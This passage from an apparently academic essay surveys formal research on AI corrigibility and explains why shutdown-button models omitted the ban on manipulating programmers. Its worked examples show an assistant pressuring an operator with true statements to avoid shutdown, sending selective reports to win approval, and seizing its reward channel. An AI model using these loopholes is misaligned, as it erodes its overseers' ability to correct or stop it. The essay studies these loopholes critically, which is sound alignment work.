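| Again and again, that her colleagues will lose their jobs if she shuts it down, which is so | Yes | No |

The objective scores sentences without accounting for what the operator comes to believe or how she decides. Saying nothing also earns +1, because an assistant that sends no messages sends no false ones. In the third case, the assistant uses true statements to pressure her. A plea such as "please don't do this to me" is neither true nor false, so the formal language can't express it. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a conference talk (Nayebi, 2025), requires that the assistant's observations entail whatever it says, so that it states "just the facts". A strict check of this rule would reject the plea but still allow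 the frightening facts.

The definition is also stricter than honesty in one respect, because Nayebi's assistant loses points for a false statement even if it believes the statement is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it believes them. Truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent that doesn't know everything, but any agent can be honest.

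This is a problem for the theorem, whose proof improves a policy by replacing false sentences with true ones. The assistant can do that only if it knows which sentences are false. Suppose it is 99% sure that a shelf is unsafe, and its operator will stop the job only if it gives her a plain warning. Stopping is worth 0, while continuing is worth −10 if the shelf is unsafe and 10 if it is sound. With the earlier weights, and no difference in impact, warning her scores 60 × 0.98 = 58.8 and silence scores 60 − 9.8 = 50.2. The best policy is therefore to give a warning that will be false one time in a hundred, which the theorem rules out. A strict ranking would make the assistant keep quiet, because silence cannot be false. The talk's rule avoids the problem if the operator will act on a report of the sensor reading, which the assistant knows for certain.

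### Whether the low-impact objective catches misleading truths

Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a true message can leave out crucial information. The proof relies on the low-impact objective to prevent irreversible actions that the human hasn't approved. In the published version, Nayebi adds that this objective also blocks statements that are "truthful but misleading toward irreversible outcomes".

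To do this, the proposal adds a measure of whether the assistant's move has changed the chance of a shutdown. The formula for this measure doesn't match the explanation beside it. The formula takes the highest chance of shutdown across all the ways the rest of the world might behave. If the operator can reach the switch, that highest chance is the same whether or not the assistant has talked her out of using it, so the formula doesn't penalise the misleading report about Monday's audit.

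According to the explanation, the objective penalises any increase or decrease in the probability of a press. That would penalise honest reports as well as misleading ones. Suppose the operator would shut the assistant down with probability 0.2 if it told her nothing, 0.1 if it mentioned only Monday's audit, and 0.9 if it also reported Tuesday's breach. The full report changes the probability most, so it receives the largest penalty, while silence receives none. On this reading, the objective has the same flaw as the 2015 formula that counted earning the programmers' trust as manipulation, and it discourages the assistant from giving the warning the operator most needs.

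Designers can choose other measures, which could in principle include the operator's ability to judge. That would come much closer to the anti-manipulation clause. But someone would first have to define and measure good judgment, which the framework doesn't do.

### The 2015 argument against penalties

Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception because an agent would look for deceptions that the definition missed. In the 2025 talk, Nayebi adds that an unlimited task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Nayebi answers both objections by limiting the task reward and treating the safety objectives as hard constraints, so that the agent never gains by looking for loopholes.

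Ranking honesty above the task solves the problem of how large to make the penalty. It prevents deception only if the definition of truthfulness has no loopholes, because a deception that the definition misses still gets the full truthfulness score, and the assistant then chooses by task reward. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, the assistant chooses, from the true messages still available, the one with the highest expected task reward given how the human will respond. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the assistant, and the operator approves half the time after a full report but 90% of the time after the selective one. The expected task rewards are then 5 and 9, so the assistant sends the selective report unless the low-impact objective prevents it.

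Ranking deference first may even increase the pressure on the operator, because an assistant that can't act without approval can improve its task reward only by influencing her answer.

The best defence of the framework is that it needn't rely on truthfulness alone. If the task reward is the operator's own payoff, an agent that misleads her usually loses the benefit of what she knows, as in the off-switch game. A ban on false statements also rules out the simplest kind of deception, and people can check a statement against the evidence more easily than they can decide whether an influence was manipulative. The framework improves on methods that let an agent lie whenever lying helps with its task. It restores the part of the anti-manipulation clause that covers false statements, but most of the rest depends on the choice of low-impact measures and the quality of the task reward.

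That reward may be a poor safeguard in practice. Nayebi suggests using the ordinary score from training on human feedback, but an assistant rewarded for pleasing people can raise its score by flattering them. For truthfulness, the first version of the paper suggests factual tests like TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model could do well on such a test and still mislead its operator about its own conduct.

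### Revisions and reception

In July 2025, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claimed to present the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. The November revision instead claimed the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, and the published version of February 2026 added that the results are not a turnkey solution for current language models. None of these versions reports an experiment. In the talk, Nayebi described a plan to build a coding or web agent based on the framework. A classifier would let the agent take some approved kinds of action without waiting, since users wouldn't want to confirm every step.

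*The Oversight Game* says the framework provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want. That is accurate for the criteria Nayebi adopted, the five about shutdown.

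## Why the button was modelled and the clause was not

Nayebi could make truthfulness a separate goal because one can check a sentence against the facts. Nobody has a similar check for whether an influence on someone's judgment is proper. This is probably a large part of why formal models left out the anti-manipulation clause, but modellers seldom explain the omission. One has to infer their reasons from research plans, criticisms of the idea and what some of them wrote years later.

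### A plan for better tools

The proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* described what a formal treatment of the whole idea would need. It was written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Patrick LaVictoire, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought the field's existing tools were inadequate for studying an agent with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators.

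Standard models separate an agent from its environment and connect the two only through fixed channels. In these models, an agent that learns from rewards receives them from a source it can't touch. A real agent might seize control of whatever delivers rewards, give itself the maximum reward from then on and defend the arrangement against interference. The same restriction can hide manipulation, because an agent limited to the messages the model allows can't find an unexpected way to influence people. Russell and LaVictoire therefore wanted models in which the operators, the AI system, its hardware and the reward channel are all part of one environment.

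They planned to build such a framework, prove theorems in it and then write software templates. They hoped to have a minimal version that could represent the shutdown problem by the summer of 2016, and to analyse an extended shutdown problem and an "idealist" problem by the autumn. In the idealist problem, a robot devoted to relieving suffering leaves for a distant humanitarian crisis instead of carrying out its operators' latest command. This problem also raised the question of how a robot could tell that nobody was coercing the operator who gave a command. So even though they defined corrigibility partly by the absence of manipulation, they planned to start their formal work with the button. They left general theorems for the second year and warned that fully general corrigibility might be impossible even in principle.

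They asked for $200,000 over two years, including $135,000 for a postdoctoral researcher who would do most of the work. MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced a $75,000 grant from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity; the researcher had not yet been chosen. That August, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *UC Berkeley* (2016), the Open Philanthropy Project gave the university $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, with Russell as its leader.

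*The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell wrote with three colleagues, closely follows one suggestion in the proposal. Russell and LaVictoire had guessed that an agent might be corrigible if it tried to maximise a human's utility while uncertain what that utility was, and they planned to test this in a game between the agent and the human. Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, listed the resulting paper among outside news and described it as tying corrigibility to uncertainty about utility. It is unclear whether the cybersecurity grant helped to pay for the paper, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank several funders but not the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

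The off-switch game needed no new framework. It treats the robot and the human as separate and lets them exchange one announcement and one reply, which is the kind of model criticised in the proposal as too restrictive. Researchers lacked the tools for other parts of the plan, which may have led them to work on the parts they could carry out with existing tools.

This can't be the whole explanation, because later researchers represented manipulation without any such framework. Carey and Everitt's chatbot manipulates its user in an ordinary causal diagram, and Holtman's factory lobbies people in an ordinary simulation. A modeller who already has a particular kind of influence in mind can represent it with an arrow from the agent's act to the human's choice. The richer framework would help with influences that nobody has thought of, but with either kind of model, a designer would still have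 to decide which influences to forbid.

### Counsel and manipulation

Any useful adviser changes what people believe, and often what they want. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, explored the difficulty this causes in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photograph albums to look through while he divides his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see every album, so the valet can influence the will by putting good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. That would clearly be manipulation, and a representative selection would be better.

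Armstrong then gives three harder versions of the case. In the first, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? In the second, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. In the third, he wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. Almost any lesson will shape his values, and many different lessons would fit his vague initial ideas.

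A designer could try to define manipulation by its methods, such as lies, threats and emotional abuse. Armstrong thinks an AI system could probably learn from examples to avoid these, but that this would achieve little if it could talk anyone into anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. The designer could instead judge an influence by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up wanting with what they ideally should want. The system would then have to do almost all the work of establishing human values, and Armstrong asks why, if it succeeded, it should not be made to pursue those values directly.

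Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he could ask the system what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it wanted to make him believe something, he would object and it would change its behaviour. It could lie, but it would then have to keep the lie consistent under further questions, and such an elaborate deception would be a much clearer violation than a slanted conversation. Armstrong pointed out that the valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will.

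Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a case that Christiano's questions would not catch. Suppose a system has a biased understanding of moral philosophy and openly offers to present the arguments for some value. It hides nothing and answers every question honestly, but its clear presentation happens to be so persuasive that the user ends up convinced of something false. Rohin Shah, also replying to Armstrong, would judge the system by its motive. He would accept it steering the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs if it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal, but not if it chose them only because they were easier for it to assess.

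Armstrong's argument is strong against a complete definition of manipulation, but researchers can work with incomplete ones. The 2015 paper did so with its formula for a "manipulative action", and it could have tried an equally rough formula for corrupting a programmer's judgment. Researchers could have used either formula to show that a design fails, but not that a design is safe.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes reviewed attempts to find a better definition. The table applies four of the tests he and Armstrong discuss to two invented cases. In one, an assistant gives its operator a true report of a fault, hoping she will reconsider a plan. In the other, a pleasant conversation leaves her wanting something she would reject on reflection.

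| An influence is manipulation if it… | True report of a fault | Pleasant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| uses a method on a forbidden list | Allowed | Allowed, unless the list covers it |
| makes her want something different from what she would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing | Forbidden, if she changes her mind | Forbidden |
| moves her away from what she would conclude with unlimited time to reflect | Allowed | Forbidden |
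| aims at a particular change in what she wants | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the assistant planned the result |

Only the test based on unlimited reflection gives the answers most people would want in both cases. But to apply it, the assistant must know what she would conclude, which is close to the knowledge of her values that Armstrong said it would need. Byrnes thinks the test is worth considering but doesn't know what training would motivate a system to follow it.

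The last test in the table has a different weakness. It requires the assistant to provide information without caring what the operator ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this is close to our intuitions, but argues that nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices confusion and plans how to clear it up, and changing what someone believes often changes what they want.

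Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no definition precise enough for an AI designer to use. In his view, we call people manipulated when we trace their actions to someone else's free will instead of their own, and we imagine free will as having no earlier cause. A system that could predict people very well could trace all their choices to earlier causes, so the distinction might be of little use to it. His suspicion seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion. Courts and doctors distinguish informed consent from undue pressure without assuming that anyone's choices are uncaused. Byrnes is also looking for a concept that would restrain one kind of AI, modelled on the human brain, and he rejects some proposals because he can't see how to train them into it. His review is better evidence that nobody has a usable definition yet than that none could exist.

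### Expecting the clause to follow from something deeper

Some of the people most concerned about manipulation expected a system with the right outlook to avoid it without a separate definition. Arbital's page on corrigibility, which Christiano assumes Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, calls finding that outlook the "hard problem of corrigibility". The agent would understand that it is flawed, that its methods for correcting itself may be flawed too, and that its programmers are less flawed, so it would let them correct it. It would not take them apart to extract what they know and then work out and apply the best correction itself, nor would it manipulate them into making what it considers a better one.

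In such an agent, the anti-manipulation clause would follow from a single idea about the agent's own fallibility. According to the page, this idea may be hard to formalise, and the page still lists the deception of programmers and the manipulation of users as separate topics. It also includes measures that wouldn't require defining manipulation. For instance, designers might remove a system's incentive to get better at modelling minds, or have it describe a plan's likely results without searching for the most effective way to present them to the user.

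Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word very broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find and correct their mistakes, stay informed about what they are doing, clarify his preferences and remain in control of his resources. He proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Most overseers prefer not to be lied to and want the agent to turn off when they press the button, so the agent would respect both wishes for the same reason.

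This approach replaces a definition of manipulation with a prediction about what the overseer would object to. Christiano argues that judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone is easier than inventing a clever deception, so a system that can invent one should also be able to make that judgment. He also expects small errors to shrink. Even an agent with an imperfect idea of the overseer's preferences would know that the overseer wanted it to improve that idea, and would build successors accordingly. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction". He did not expect anyone to specify corrigibility in a simple form that an algorithm could use, and did not think anyone needed to. He gave about a 50% chance that researchers could state a clean and important concept of it in advance.

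Wei Dai's objection that the agent can help change the overseer's preferences applies here as well. Christiano answered that the agent should follow the current user, whose preferences include wishes about how their values should develop. Wei Dai replied that many users have only a vague idea of this, so the agent's own tendencies might largely decide the result. In that case the agent could change the user's values a great deal while respecting the user's preferences at every step.

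According to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky had a different worry, that a system which seemed to have learned corrigibility from examples might behave very differently once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. On this view, people should rely only on a principle simple enough to formalise and check. Yudkowsky and Christiano both hoped to get the clause from something broader, but only Yudkowsky needed that broader principle stated formally.

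Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that designers make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. According to the notes to Harms's 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, earlier approaches tended to treat corrigibility as a constraint on another goal, such as making the world good, and that goal gave the system reasons to resist. Harms also objects to building corrigibility from separate parts such as shutdown, comparing this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together.

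Harms nevertheless tried to write down a formal measure of the whole. It begins with a person's power:

power = (how well things go by her values when her actions express them) − (how well they go by her values when her actions express other values, chosen at random).

Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other drink 0. If a servant brings whatever she orders, she gets 10 when she orders according to her own taste and 5 on average when she orders according to a random one. Her power is the difference, 5. If the servant ignores her orders and brings the drink he thinks she wants, her orders make no difference, so her power is 0, even if he always guesses correctly.

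An agent that maximised Alice's power alone might reshape her values whenever that gave her more power. Harms therefore multiplied two quantities:

corrigibility = (her gain in power compared with the agent doing nothing) × (how similar her values are to what they would have been if it had done nothing).

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose discussing the history of philosophy with Alice would increase her power by 10 but change her values enough to reduce the similarity to 0.6. The conversation scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. If avoiding the subject would increase her power by 8 and leave her values unchanged, it scores 8, so the agent avoids the subject. Harms recognised this fault and, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, admitted knowing no better way to separate harmful changes in values from welcome ones.

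In 2025 Harms reported a worse fault and advised keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. The formula was supposed to reward serving people's choices, but the term it subtracts describes the normal situation, in which a person's actions match their values. An agent could therefore raise its score by making things terrible whenever people acted on their own values.

Researchers are still working on a definition of corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), Harms announced $132,000 in grants to eight projects, chosen from more than 100 applications requesting a total of about $2.5 million. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to spend eight weeks formalising corrigibility and trying to prove that a corrigible system will allow shutdown. This reverses the approach of 2015, which started from shutdown. Harms is unsure whether they will make progress.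 Another grant, of $35,000, will fund a test of how corrigibly language models behave in simulated tasks.

The hope for a deeper principle helps explain why Christiano, who wrote at length about corrigibility in a broad sense, produced no formal version of the clause. Most people working on the button were not looking for such a principle, so this hope doesn't explain why they left the clause out.

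### A problem that outsiders could work on

Yudkowsky and Soares give the most direct account of why they chose the button, in later writing reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They recall wanting to interest outside researchers in the problem of AI systems that resist having their goals changed, which seemed relatively easy to explain. The simplest version was a button that switched an agent from one utility function to another. They made the second function "shut down", which showed people why anyone would want such a button.

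MIRI held workshops on the problem, and one included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody found a really good solution. Grantmakers and journal editors had trouble seeing the point. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a surprising number of people concluded from the simple puzzles that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical. These recollections date from about a decade later, but they fit the purpose the 2015 paper gave for its model.

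The button problem did attract outsiders. Thornley's theorems began as part of an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest, and Thornley wrote them up partly to interest academic philosophers and decision theorists. Thornley thought they could help because a solution would probably consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions lead to the right behaviour, and a way to train agents to meet them. Decision theorists are used to supplying the first two. Defining manipulation would have drawn them into a dispute that philosophers of language, action and ethics have not settled.

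The five desiderata were attractive for a similar reason, since a reader can check a claim to meet them against the list. Carey tested the off-switch game against them, Holtman extended them, and Nayebi claimed to meet them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It is much harder to say what a complete solution to "do not manipulate your programmers" would look like. Each paper that used the desiderata also made them a more natural starting point for the next, although no author gives this as the reason for leaving out the clause.

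Of these explanations, the lack of a definition and the convenience of the button seem to account for the most, and they reinforced each other. The parts of the clause that later returned to formal work support this reading, because each has a standard to judge it by. Nayebi's ban on false statements is judged against the facts, and Carey and Everitt's vigilance is judged against the human's true utility function. Designers have no standard they can apply to flattery and pressure that use only true statements, and formal models of corrigibility still handle these parts of the clause worst.

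### The same subject under other names

Formal research on deception continued outside the study of corrigibility. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used causal models to define deception. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the first agent does not believe. They infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, so the definition can apply to a system whose inner workings nobody understands. It is close to the traditional definition of deception and covers misleading truths as well as lies. It does not treat programmers or correction differently from other targets or subjects of deception.

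Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt dealt with manipulation more broadly in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Their method lets designers mark part of a situation, such as a person's opinions, as "delicate", meaning that the agent should not use it as a means to an end. The agent then ignores any benefit that its actions bring about through that part.

In the earlier example, the flattering report earned 2 more than the plain one only because it improved the operator's opinion. Under a path-specific objective, the agent values the flattering report as if her opinion were what it would have been after the plain one. Both reports are then worth 10, so the agent prefers the plain one if flattery takes any effort. The method doesn't require a definition of manipulation, but it has the same drawbacks as other forms of indifference.

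Carey and Everitt, two of that paper's three authors, went on to write *Human Control*. They were therefore working on both manipulation and corrigibility, and by 2022 they had mathematics that could represent a person's opinions as something for an agent to leave alone. This suggests that researchers were still interested in manipulation and had a way to model it. Manipulation had become a separate topic with its own definitions, while "corrigibility" in formal papers usually meant the button. Christiano's interests also moved, towards getting a system to report what it knows. A commenter on his 2017 essay later asked how that problem was connected to corrigibility.

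The clause also survived in the written instructions that developers give their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Its list of broadly safe behaviours includes not deceiving or manipulating Claude's "principals", meaning Anthropic itself and the businesses and people who give Claude instructions. The list also includes not undermining the principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Both rules closely resemble the prose conditions of 2015.

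Anthropic's ban on manipulation is also broader than the 2015 clause because it protects people other than principals. Claude should not influence anyone by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This would cover the frightened customers left out of the button models. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Like Christiano's question about the purpose of a conversation, this rule would catch much flattery, though it would miss Wei Dai's honest but biased adviser, who would be happy to disclose everything.
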